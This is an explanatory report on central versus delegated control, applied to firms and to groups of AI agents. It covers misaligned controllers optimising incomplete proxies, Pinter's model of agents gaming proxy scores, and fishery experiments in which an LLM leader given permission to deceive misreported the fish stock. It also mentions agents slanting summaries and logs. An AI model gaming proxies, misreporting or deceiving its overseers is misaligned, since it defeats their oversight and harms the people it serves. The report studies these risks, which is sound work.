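| 10 | 1.91 | 2.1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |

Whenever the managers are biased at all, headquarters learns more from them than they learn from each other. Headquarters wants the best for both divisions, so its aim is closer to each manager's aim than the managers' aims are to each other. This advantage shrinks as δ grows, and both columns converge to 14.3% in the limit.

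### When local decisions win

The next table gives the average total loss when everyone talks strategically. Conditions are spread evenly over a range and have the same variance as in the ±1 case, so a fully informed controller would again lose 0.80 at δ = 1.

| Coordination weight δ | Headquarters decides, λ = 1 | Managers decide, λ = 1 | Headquarters decides, λ = 0.6 | Managers decide, λ = 0.6 |
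|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.332 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.843 | 0.839 |
| 10 | 1.116 | 1.144 | 1.0271 | 1.0269 |

With fully self-interested managers and δ = 1, headquarters therefore does better than the managers, even though the uninformed controller did worse than informed managers in the worked case. Even vague reports help headquarters a lot.

Alonso and colleagues prove a general result for two divisions of equal size that decide at the same time:

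- If λ is above ½ but below 17/28, or about 0.61, local decisions win however important coordination is.
- If δ is small enough, local decisions win however biased the managers are. For fully self-interested managers, the formulas put the limit at a δ of about 0.2.
- Otherwise, headquarters wins once the bias passes a threshold that depends on δ.

The arrangements perform equally well when managers have no bias or when coordination does not matter. The difference between them also approaches zero as coordination comes to outweigh everything else.

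Local control works better when biases are small, because a slightly biased decision is close to the best one and does almost as well, while even slightly biased reports lose useful information. That loss affects headquarters more because it has no direct knowledge of either division.

So local decisions can be better even when coordination matters greatly, but the managers have to be fairly public-spirited. At λ = 17/28, a manager counts each euro the other division loses as about 65 cents of her own. The advantage can also be too small for a real firm to notice. At δ = 10 and λ = 0.6, local control lowers a loss of about 1.03 by only 0.0002. The result is better read as a reason not to centralise just because coordination is important than as a strong argument for local control.

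The order of decisions matters too. If one division decides first, its manager can choose what she prefers, knowing that the other division will have to adjust. Control by headquarters then works better for any given bias once coordination is important enough, but however high its importance δ, local control still works better if the bias is small enough.

Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors as a firm that coordinated its divisions without giving up local control. Before 1918, its division managers earned a share of only their own division's profits. Alfred Sloan, its long-time president, later set up committees where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas. The company also introduced a bonus plan that rewarded managers for the whole firm's results as well. Sloan thought the plan mattered almost as much as the committees in making decentralisation work. The example fits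 the model, but Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested the model's predictions.

### Divisions that are not alike

Real divisions often differ in how much they depend on each other. A small division that buys parts from a large one may have to follow the large one's plans, while the large one can sell elsewhere. In *Governing Adaptation* (2008), Rantakari independently developed a very similar model that allows for such differences. His main analysis assumes that managers care only about their own divisions.

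Rantakari also finds that, for similar divisions, central control has its largest advantage when coordination is moderately important. The advantage shrinks toward zero when the divisions hardly depend on each other, because managers then have little reason to mislead headquarters, and when coordination is nearly all that matters, because managers then coordinate well without headquarters.

With very different divisions, two mixed arrangements can beat both full central control and full local control.

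In the first, headquarters takes over one division and leaves the other alone. It often helps to take over the less dependent one, because its manager would otherwise do what suits her and force the more dependent division to follow. The more dependent division's manager already cares a lot about matching the other division's decision, so headquarters can let her decide without relying on her reports about what to do.

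In the second, one manager makes both decisions, and it should be the manager whose division cares less about coordination. Either manager would match the two decisions perfectly, so the choice of manager only affects whose local conditions the decisions fit. In the worked case, manager 1 would set both decisions to +1, and the total loss would be 4 because division 2's decision would be a distance of 2 from its local condition. If division 2 cared only about matching, the loss from the same decisions would be zero.

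Rantakari also finds that general volatility is no reason to decentralise. If conditions become more variable in both divisions alike, the losses under every arrangement grow in proportion, so the ranking of the arrangements stays the same. But a division whose conditions vary more than the other's should get more authority.

Rantakari uses IBM as an illustration. In 1980, the company gave a small new division wide freedom to develop a personal computer. The product succeeded, but the division's interests began to clash with those of the mainframe business, and IBM took back control in 1985. He thinks this decision was reasonable given what IBM expected then, but wrong in hindsight. The case cannot show that the model would have predicted the right choice.

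*Governing Adaptation* states in its abstract that centralised decision-making always does worse than decentralised if conflicts are small enough. But in the paper's analysis, this holds when the divisions are alike, and when they differ, headquarters should in some cases keep one or both decisions, however small the conflict.

The basic comparison also leaves out a weakness of local control. A manager may prefer not to listen to the other division, because if she listens, she will accommodate its plans, and its manager will exploit this by adapting further to his own division's conditions. If managers refuse to listen, communication between divisions breaks down, and central control may be better even where the model predicts a near tie.

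A firm could avoid this problem by making each manager's pay depend equally on both divisions' results. Alonso and colleagues note that all arrangements would then perform equally well. But managers also need a reason to work hard for their own division. Rantakari (2007), in *Essays in Organizational Economics*, considers managers who must work to learn about local conditions, and who learn less when their pay depends less on their own division's results. He concludes that headquarters should decide only when coordination is important enough and aligning the managers' incentives would damage the quality of their information too much.

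### When delegation loses nothing

These results depend on headquarters being unable to make binding promises. Suppose it could commit to setting each decision at half the condition that the division's manager reports. A self-interested manager who couldn't talk to the other division would choose the same decision at δ = 1, so she would have no reason to lie. A controller that can make binding promises can copy any local arrangement in this way, including those in which the managers talk to each other. But such a promise is hard to keep, because once the reports are in, headquarters can reduce the total loss by compromising between them. Managers who expect this will exaggerate.

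The general version of this argument is the Revelation Principle, whose implications Mookherjee (2006) reviews in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*. Under this principle, a central controller that has the agents report what they know and wait for instructions can do at least as well as any arrangement that delegates decisions. This requires that the controller can keep its promises, that communication, calculation and complicated contracts use no resources, and that the agents do not collude.

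Even under these assumptions, delegation may do equally well, and it may be simpler. Mookherjee's main example is a buyer who needs inputs from two suppliers, each of which knows only its own costs. The buyer can deal with both, or hire one as the main contractor and let it hire the other. The main contractor will tend to give the subcontractor too little work, because it profits more from work it does itself. It also knows what the subcontractor charges and can add a markup to that price. Three conditions together are enough to remove these problems:

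1. The buyer can observe either how much the main contractor produces itself or how much it pays the subcontractor. The buyer can then subsidise subcontracting or tax in-house work to correct the balance.
2. The main contractor signs with the buyer before it talks to the subcontractor. At that point it does not yet know the subcontractor's price, so the buyer can charge in advance for the profit it expects to make from knowing the price later.
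3. The main contractor does not mind risk and can afford to make a loss. Otherwise it might refuse to pay in advance for an uncertain profit.

If the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the first condition is unnecessary, because the main contractor cannot replace the subcontractor's work with its own. Otherwise, Mookherjee describes all three conditions as necessary except in exceptional cases. The third condition is plausible for a large construction firm but not for most employed managers, who dislike risk and cannot cover a large loss.

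Delegation can also be strictly better when messages are limited. Suppose a supplier's cost can take any value, but the supplier can send the buyer only one of a few messages, such as "low", "medium" or "high". A main contractor can then use its own exact cost to divide the work, while the buyer has only the rough message. If the three conditions hold and costs have a suitable mathematical form, delegation beats the usual central arrangements for any finite number of possible messages. Researchers have not shown that it beats every possible central arrangement.

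Collusion undermines the first condition. If the buyer subsidises subcontracting, the two suppliers can overstate how much work the subcontractor did and share the extra subsidy. The buyer then has to check their claims, which may be as hard as controlling both suppliers directly.

### When the controller can watch

A controller of software agents may not need to rely on reports, because it can often read the same files, messages and sensor data as its subordinates. In the two-division model, a headquarters that sees both conditions loses 0.80 on average at δ = 1, and no local arrangement can do better. The copying argument applies here again, and it depends on the controller wanting what is good for the group.

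Partial monitoring may not be enough to justify central control. If headquarters ignores reports and relies only on what it can see, then in the model at δ = 1 it does better than fully self-interested local managers if monitoring leaves less than about 17% of the uncertainty. With λ = 0.6, monitoring has to leave less than about 3%. So the better the subordinates' aims match the group's, the more completely a controller has to see their situation before it should overrule them.

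Monitoring can also help the subordinates. If both managers saw the same data as headquarters, self-interested managers would lose 0.89 instead of 1.00, and managers with λ = 0.6 would lose about 0.805. A shared log could therefore provide much of the benefit of central control, especially among agents with similar aims.

Monitoring helps a controller only if it sees the facts themselves. If a subordinate reads 500 pages and writes a one-page summary, the controller sees only a report, which the subordinate can slant. The subordinate can also slant an activity log that it writes itself. The controller could read all 500 pages, but it would then be repeating the subordinate's work, and it could not do that for many subordinates. It could instead check a random sample of what subordinates report against the original pages, which would make exaggeration risky without requiring the controller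 to read everything.

Software may also weaken two other assumptions in the model. A programmer can write a fixed rule for turning reports into decisions, and if the controller cannot change the rule later, its promises become credible. The owner of a team of agents can also instruct each one to value the whole team's results, and may then not have to reward it separately for working hard on its own part. But the instruction has to work as intended, and it is not an option when the agents serve different users. An agent that books clinic appointments for one patient is supposed to put that patient first, so it has a reason to make the case sound more urgent than it is.

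## What happens when the controller's own aim differs from its subordinates'?

The headquarters in the previous section lacked facts, but it wanted what was best for both divisions. When a controller's aim may differ from the group's, central control helps on average only if that aim is close enough to the group's or likely enough to match it. How close or how likely it must be depends on how well the agents would do alone and how much damage a bad controller could do.

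### Ten agents and 1,024 plans

An invented example shows the trade-off. Ten agents each have two possible actions, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint plans. The welfare W of each plan is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is an extreme case of interaction, because when one agent changes its action, the new plan's welfare is unrelated to the old plan's.

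An aligned controller picks the best of the 1,024 plans. According to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, the largest of n such draws averages about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.25 for n = 1,024.

A controller with a different aim scores each plan by that aim and picks the plan with the highest score. Let r be the correlation between these scores and W, which is 1 if they agree perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose each score is rW + √(1 − r²) × noise, where the noise is an independent standard normal draw. The scores then also have a standard normal distribution, so the highest is again about 3.25. Plans with score s have an average welfare of r × s, so the chosen plan's average welfare is about 3.25r, or about −3.25 if the controller is hostile (r = −1).

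Suppose there is no controller and the agents take turns, each switching its action whenever that raises W. They stop at a local optimum, a plan that no single switch can improve. The same mathematics describes the evolution of genes, and a formula in *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) gives 1,024/11, or about 93, local optima. Each is the best of 11 plans, itself and the ten that are one switch away, so a typical one is worth about 1.59. The controller therefore does better than the agents only if 3.25r is more than 1.59, or r is more than 0.49.

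This threshold is slightly too low, because agents tend to stop at local optima that are better than the typical one. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) shows this for walks that take a random improvement at each step and for walks that always take the largest improvement, which end higher. With ten agents and a random starting plan, the first kind of walk ends at about 1.76 on average and the second at about 1.92, so r must exceed 0.54 for the first and 0.59 for the second.

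On the other hand, these agents all want to raise W. Agents that pursue their own payoffs may reach a much worse plan. If that plan were only average, worth 0, any controller with a positive r would be an improvement.

A larger group gives the controller more plans to choose from, which raises the best outcome and lowers the worst.

| Agents | Joint plans | Aligned controller | Typical local optimum | Hostile controller | Break-even r |
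|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 2.07 | 1.27 | −2.07 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.59 | −3.25 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.87 | 1.89 | −4.87 | 0.39 |

Going from ten agents to twenty raises the coordination gain from 1.66 to 2.98. It also raises the damage a hostile controller does, compared with leaving the agents alone, from 4.84 to 6.76. The break-even correlation falls, so a larger group can benefit from a controller whose aim is further from its own.

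The comparison changes if the agents' actions don't interact. If each action contributes separately to W, scaled so that the value of a random plan still has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the agents reach the best plan without a controller, as in the earlier additive case. That plan has an average value of 1.78. A controller with correlation r gets 1.78r on average, so it matches the agents only when r = 1 and does worse with any misalignment.

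Most real groups lie between these extremes. For genes, *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* reports that measured landscapes show some interaction but are far from the fully random case. If groups of agents are similar, a controller of ten agents probably needs a correlation well above one half.

### How likely alignment has to be

People who appoint a controller often don't know its aim, only roughly how likely it is to be the right one. Let H be welfare under an aligned controller, L welfare under a misaligned one, and D welfare when the agents decide separately. If the controller is aligned with probability p, central control is better on average when

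pH + (1 − p)L > D, which means p > (D − L)/(H − L).

For the two self-driving cars, an aligned controller achieves 8, the controller paid by the cafés achieves 0, and the cars achieve 6 by themselves. Central control therefore does better on average only if the probability that the controller is aligned is above 6/8, or 75%. In the ten-agent example, the threshold is 74% if a misaligned controller is hostile, and 49% if its aim is unrelated to W.

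The highest tolerable chance of misalignment is 1 minus the threshold, or (H − D)/(H − L). This is the coordination gain divided by the difference between the good and bad outcomes. In the next table, H stays at 8 and D at 6 while the bad outcome, L, gets worse.

| Welfare under a misaligned controller, L | Required chance of alignment | Tolerable chance of misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
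| −10 | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| −100 | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| −1,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| −1,000,000 | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |

As L gets worse, the required p approaches 100%. A larger coordination gain raises the tolerable chance of misalignment only roughly in proportion. With L at −1,000, raising the gain from 2 to 10 raises that chance from 0.2% to about 1%. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance that an AI system has the wrong aim precisely enough to tell these figures apart. For catastrophic losses, limiting how bad L can get is therefore more practical than trying to show that p is high enough.

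The threshold can also be low. In the simulated fishery described earlier, H is 120 tons per agent, D is 66 for GPT-4o agents, and L is 20 if a misaligned manager empties the lake at once. An appointed manager would therefore need only a 46% chance of being aligned. For the seven models whose agents caught barely more than 20 tons each, the threshold is close to zero, because a misaligned manager would reduce the catch only slightly.

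If a controller can be dismissed, it is worth using at a much lower probability of being aligned. Suppose the two cars' passengers would notice the detour past the cafés on the first day and cancel the service, after which the cars would choose for themselves. Over n days, an aligned controller brings 8n, a misaligned one brings 6(n − 1), and the cars alone bring 6n. The threshold probability is then 3/(n + 3), which is 75% for one day and 9% for 30 days. This calculation fails if the controller behaves well until it has become difficult to dismiss, or if the first day's damage is permanent.

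The rule compares averages, so people who could not recover from the bad outcome should demand a higher p. It also assumes that the controller is either aligned or not. If the controller might have any of several aims, people should compare D with the average welfare across those aims.

### Targets that leave something out

Misaligned controllers more often pursue a proxy objective than a hostile aim. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this does unlimited damage. Their model has one person and one robot, which plays the part of the controller, and it makes the following assumptions:

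- The person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those are in full use, raising one attribute means lowering another.
- The proxy objective rises with each attribute it counts, but it omits at least one.
- The robot changes the world gradually and keeps going until the proxy reaches its maximum or grows without limit.
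- Nobody changes the proxy along the way.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective ends at its lowest possible value. If such an attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective includes.

A controller whose aim differs from its subordinates' may reduce their total payoff, W, only slightly, even if it harms one of them badly. Suppose a controller divides 100 hours of machine time among ten agents, and each agent's payoff is the square root of its hours. With 10 hours each, W is 31.6. A controller that maximises the total payoff of only nine agents gives them 11.1 hours each and the tenth agent nothing. The tenth agent's payoff falls to zero, but W falls by only 5%, to 30.0.

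Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy reduces utility without limit. It requires that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be closed and bounded. This holds, for example, when the extra benefit each attribute brings per unit of resources decreases to zero, given some further conditions. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level u, however low, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition on the possible states fails, this guarantee fails for at least some incomplete proxy.

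In the machine-time example, no payoff can fall below zero, so the loss is limited. If payoffs were the logarithm of the hours, the tenth agent's payoff would fall without limit as its hours approached zero, and W would fall with it.

The damage may appear only late. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is given a score. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

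For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.8 each, and no score can fall below zero. Utility is then 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero, and utility falls to 14.1. Early tests would have shown the proxy and utility rising together.

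### Remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to the set-up prevent this, under the additional assumptions that utility and the resource limit are smooth and that returns never increase.

**Freezing what the proxy omits.** If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the proxy weighs the others as the person would, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But the robot may gain very little. The recommender would stay at 17.6, because diversity and well-being already use up the resources it would need. It is also hard to stop a robot from affecting things that nobody listed.

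The person can check the robot at regular intervals and change its proxy or switch it off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, because it could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first check. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources, the person can tell it to raise the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. Utility is then certain to rise until the next-best attribute adds just as much, provided the checks are frequent enough for the robot's speed. In the recommender example, the designers were right to start with revenue and engagement, but they should have stopped the system when all four scores reached 5.

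To combine the two approaches, the person lets the robot trade only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one at each check, and freezes the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state. The recommender could trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, and then well-being for engagement, for a total of 20.

To update the proxy, with or without freezing, the person must know at every check how much each attribute matters, including attributes that are hard to measure. The robot must also not interfere with the updates. The theorem therefore makes a good case against giving a powerful controller a fixed target and leaving it alone, but its remedies require much of the knowledge that the person would have needed to write a complete proxy.

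### Targets that weigh things wrongly

A proxy can also include every attribute and still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that increase with every attribute but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates.

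Suppose a restaurant's controller values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Within a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. If the controller puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that any state in which no attribute can rise without another falling is optimal under some proxy of this kind. The worst possible result is therefore the worst of those states. How bad that is depends on what is physically possible, but at least the controller doesn't waste resources.

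Cross and colleagues also give an example with joint plans, in which a controller sets two railway switches that each send one train straight on or make it turn. The people in charge value the four plans at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they would crash. The controller assigns the same values to the first three plans but gives the crash a 1, so it chooses the crash.

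Correlation is an imperfect measure of alignment. Suppose the controller in the ten-agent example scored all 1,024 plans correctly, except that it put the worst plan just above the best. Its correlation with W would be about 0.98, but it would obtain −3.25. The estimate of 3.25r applies when a controller's errors are like random noise. A single large error can cancel all the benefit if it gives a bad plan the highest score, because a controller that searches every plan will choose that one.

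Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect bad outcomes from capable systems. In its model, most outcomes that a skilled agent could bring about are nearly worthless, while the present state of the world is fairly good. An agent that acts at random does little harm, because changing the world drastically takes skill. A skilled agent with a poor objective can reach the outcome that scores highest on that objective, which will probably be one of the many worthless ones. The paper proves that making the objective safe can require a prohibitive amount of information about what people want.

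Similarly, in the ten-agent example, a controller whose aim is unrelated to W picks an average plan, worth 0, and the group loses the 1.59 it would have reached without the controller. If average plans were very bad, the result would be catastrophic even if the controller wasn't hostile.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting outcomes form groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still gives no information about the others. People's values probably have more structure, so a target learned from examples may generalise better than it does in their model. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy with very little information can still improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it only weakly.

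### One AI controller for many firms

The examples so far compare one controller with none, but a few AI providers might each control the agents of many firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model of this case. In the model, putting more firms under one controller can raise or lower the amount of resources that AI agents divert from their owners' purposes, even though the controller's aim stays the same.

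Each firm in the model gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses part of it for useful work and diverts the rest to raising a proxy score, for example by passing tests without solving the problem they were meant to check. It values both the firm's expected profit and this score. The firm then hires workers from a fixed pool, and wages adjust until everyone has a job. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss becomes, which destroys part of everyone's income but does not affect the proxy scores.

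When every firm has its own agent, market prices limit diversion. If all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so agents have a reason to do more of it. Expecting the common loss has the opposite effect, because it makes future profit worth less to agents without changing the value of the score.

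Pinter then divides the firms equally among N controllers. Each serves a share α = 1/N of the firms and maximises the sum of its clients' expected profits and proxy scores. If controllers divert some capacity and all make the same choice, then

ψ/(b₀ + b) = m(γY/a) × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ].

The left side is the extra score from diverting one more unit of capacity, where b is the amount diverted and ψ and b₀ describe the score. The right side is the expected profit the controller gives up by doing so, where a is the capacity in useful work, Y is output, and m is the share of income that people expect to keep after the common loss. The exponents γ and ℓ measure how strongly output depends on AI and on labour, and e is the proportional fall in m for each extra unit diverted.

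With very many controllers, α is close to 0 and the bracket equals 1. A larger controller changes it in two ways:

- **Wages.** Diversion lowers wages, which saves money for all the controller's clients. A small controller ignores this because it can't noticeably affect the wage. A large one takes it into account, so diversion seems less expensive. This is the term −ℓα.
- **Risk.** Diversion makes the common loss likelier, which threatens the profits of all the controller's clients. A small controller ignores this too, because one firm's diversion barely changes the risk. A large one takes it into account, so diversion seems more expensive. This is the last term in the bracket.

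Workers lose what the firms save in wages, and output also falls, so people as a whole are worse off. The controller has only a partial interest in avoiding this overall loss, because it counts its clients' profits but not their workers' wages.

Pinter's appendix shows which effect is stronger. If the risk of a common loss does not depend on diversion, only the wage effect remains, and concentrating control raises diversion or leaves it at zero. If the risk does depend on diversion, a small increase in concentration raises diversion when ea < γℓ/(1 − ℓ) and lowers it when ea exceeds that value.

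The table shows the share of capacity diverted, calculated from the formula with Pinter's illustrative values (ℓ = 0.4, γ = 0.2, ψ = 0.12, b₀ = 0.1 and a total capacity of 1). In the right-hand column, the common loss halves everyone's income and occurs with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the average amount diverted and e here is the usual constant 2.718.

| Controllers | No common loss | Common loss that depends on diversion |
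|---|---|---|
| Very many | 33% | 38% |
| Two | 40% | 32% |
| One | 49% | 24% |

In the left-hand column, a single controller diverts about 50% more than many small ones would. In the right-hand column, it diverts over a third less than they would, and the chance of the common loss falls from about 32% to 21%. If the risk rose a little less than half as steeply with diversion, the two effects would cancel out, so the number of controllers would make no difference.

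Separate agents may also divert a lot because each expects the others to do so, and therefore expects to lose its profits anyway. A single controller can avoid this. In one of Pinter's examples, where the common loss is very severe, separate agents might divert 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, depending on what they expect of one another. With the same values, a single controller would divert nothing, because it does not have to guess what other agents will do and the loss would be too great.

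It is unclear which case is more realistic. Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to suggest plausible values for a software industry in which every firm has its own agent. Their central answers imply that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with a yearly chance of a common loss between 0.1% and 1.3%. For all twelve answers, ea is at most about 0.03, far below the threshold of 0.15, so concentrating control would raise diversion. With one of the Claude answers, diversion would rise from 2% under separate agents to about 45% under a single controller.

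The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The jump is so large partly because these calculations assume that labour matters a lot to output, which strengthens the wage effect, and that the score stays rewarding even after an agent has diverted much of its capacity. The language models' answers are also guesses, and Pinter notes that some of their more pessimistic scenarios have a far higher chance of a common loss.

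## What have experiments with good and bad leaders found?

The break-even rule requires measuring how well a group does with a good controller, a bad one and none. In a simulated fishery run by language-model agents, having a leader was usually better than having none, even when the chance of getting a good one was small, but mainly because most groups without a leader did badly. Evidence from real countries shows that individual leaders matter most where they face few constraints, and that they can do either good or harm.

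### Eight agents, one lake and a leader

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) took all three measurements with AgentElect, an extension of the GovSim fishery described earlier. Eight agents share the 100-ton lake for up to six months, and the remaining fish multiply each month by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling. Welfare W is the total catch. Emptying the lake in the first month gives 100 tons. A planner who left about 45 tons in the lake each month and emptied it in the last month would catch about 291 tons on average.

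In some groups, one agent is the leader throughout. Its instructions give it one of four dispositions, based on a psychological scale of how much people value others' rewards compared with their own:

- An altruistic leader gives up some of its own catch to help the others.
- A prosocial leader wants both itself and the others to do well.
- An individualistic leader cares only about its own catch.
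- A competitive leader wants a large catch for itself and small ones for the others.

The other agents have neutral instructions to earn as much as they can in the long run.

Each month, the leader writes an agenda, which usually proposes a quota. All the agents, including the leader, then privately choose how much to catch, and nobody enforces the quota. Afterwards, the leader reports on the catches and opens a discussion. These leaders have less power than a controller who decides every catch, because they can only persuade.

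In groups with elections, four of the eight agents are candidates with a mix of dispositions. Every month, the other four elect one of the candidates as leader.

The table shows the results for GPT-4o when every agent had instructions to be honest. The row for elected leaders averages 30 runs, and each other row averages 10.

| Leader | Total catch (tons) | Months survived | Runs that lasted all six months |
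|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 220.6 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Altruistic | 181.9 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Elected | 178.6 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Individualistic | 165.1 | 3.2 | 40% |
| None | 118.1 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Competitive | 101.2 | 1.1 | 0% |

A group with a prosocial leader caught nearly twice as much as a leaderless group, even though the leader had no power to punish. In one such run, the agents agreed on a limit of 5 tons each and set up a working group to track how fast the fish stock regrew. Leaders also gave way to other agents, as when an altruistic leader in another run proposed 4.1 tons each. An agent that had caught 20 tons the month before asked for 6, several others backed the request, and the leader settled on 5.5.

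The groups with the most generous leaders did not catch the most fish. Altruistic leaders took only about 3 tons a month themselves, although roughly 6 per agent would have been sustainable in an average month. In one set of runs with GPT-4.1, the lake survived every time under an altruistic leader, but the group caught only 103 tons in six months.

The competitive leader also fished, so its result reflects both its leadership and its own catch. That catch averaged about 35 tons a month, over a third of a full lake. To keep the stock near half full, the other seven agents would have had to take only about 2 tons each. Part of the damage therefore came from having a greedy member, regardless of who was in charge.

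The elected groups help separate these effects. Two of the three candidate mixes included a competitive candidate, which rarely won. In those groups, it took about 11 tons a month, and the total catch was 171 to 179 tons. A greedy agent therefore seems to have done much less harm out of office. But the same groups also contained candidates who cared about the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of holding office.

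### Other models, larger groups and dishonest agents

Faulkner and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also ran GPT-4.1 in groups of 20. In half of the runs, the instructions allowed all agents to hide their reasoning and manipulate what they said in public. The next table gives the average catch in tons. Its last column applies the break-even rule from the previous section, with the prosocial leader as the good controller and the competitive leader as the bad one.

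| Model, group size and instructions | Prosocial | Competitive | Elected | None | Required chance of a prosocial leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 221 | 101 | 179 | 118 | 14% |
| GPT-4o, 8, may deceive | 197 | 100 | 168 | 118 | 18% |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 173 | 100 | 178 | 153 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1, 8, may deceive | 166 | 100 | 133 | 127 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 224 | 100 | 213 | 114 | 11% |
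| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, may deceive | 211 | 100 | 206 | 129 | 26% |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 173 | 105 | 161 | 100 | None |
| GPT-4.1, 20, may deceive | 135 | 100 | 134 | 100 | None |

Leaders mattered more in the larger groups. Leaderless groups of 20 emptied the lake in the first month of every run, while leaderless groups of eight survived all six months in 30% of runs with the same model. With honest instructions, a prosocial leader added about 20 tons to a group of eight and 73 tons to a group of 20.

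Permission to deceive lowered the catch in most groups with a leader. Only the leader saw the true figures before writing its monthly report, so it could mislead the rest. In one run, the agents tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held 100. The competitive leader listed the catches correctly, but doubled the stock before subtracting them, and told the group that 56 tons were left.

Averaged over the whole study, groups with an elected leader caught 55.4% more than leaderless groups and survived 128.6% longer. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with a fixed leader. But the average for fixed leaders gives equal weight to all four dispositions, so it reflects a leader chosen at random. A fixed prosocial leader did better than an elected one in seven of the eight rows above, although some of those gaps are tiny.

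The voters had an easy task. Leaders were told not to reveal their place on the psychological scale, but the sample agendas reveal it. One competitive candidate that was free to deceive still announced that its main aim was to maximise its own income. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. The task would have been harder if a candidate had hidden its aim well.

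### Why a 14% chance was enough

For GPT-4o with honest instructions, the rule gives

p > (118.1 − 101.2)/(220.6 − 101.2) = 0.14.

If a leader is either prosocial or competitive, a group should therefore accept it even if the chance that it is prosocial is only 14%. In the groups of 20, any chance is enough, because groups with a competitive leader did no worse than groups with no leader.

This figure is weak evidence of how dangerous a bad controller is in general. A leader that empties the lake still leaves the agents with 100 tons of fish to sell, so W can't fall much below the initial stock. The leaderless GPT-4o groups also always collapsed within the six months, so a bad leader could do little further harm. If a competitive leader could also do lasting damage that brought W down to −1,000, the required chance would be 92%.

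The result also depends on what people want from the fishery. Leaderless Gemini groups with honest instructions caught only 114 tons, but they kept the lake alive in 90% of runs. Prosocial leaders kept it alive in all of them, and competitive leaders in none. If the aim is to preserve the lake, the required chance rises from 11% to 90%. The 11% figure for the catch is also partly a result of stopping after six months. If the fishery continued for decades and both kinds of group kept up their average catch, a competitive leader's single haul of 100 tons would barely affect the total, and the required chance would rise to about 51%.

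GPT-4.1's 72% is the least certain figure in the table. It depends on a 20-ton gap between prosocial leaders and no leader, and with ten runs each, chance could easily produce a gap that size. The evidence is clearer that eight GPT-4.1 agents managed fairly well without a leader. A fixed leader with a random disposition added nothing to their catch (151 tons with the leader, 153 without), but it raised GPT-4o's from 118 to 167.

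These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have less need for a leader. But the newer models in *Draining the Energy Commons*, which could not communicate, still ran down their shared reserve.

### When selfish leaders kept the group alive

In a different simulation, groups survived more often under selfish leaders than under generous ones. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash play Port of Mars, a game about an early settlement on Mars. Five players spend nine rounds dividing their time between repairing shared infrastructure and collecting resources that earn them points. They can also play "dirty" cards, which earn points but damage the infrastructure. If the infrastructure fails completely, everyone's points drop to zero.

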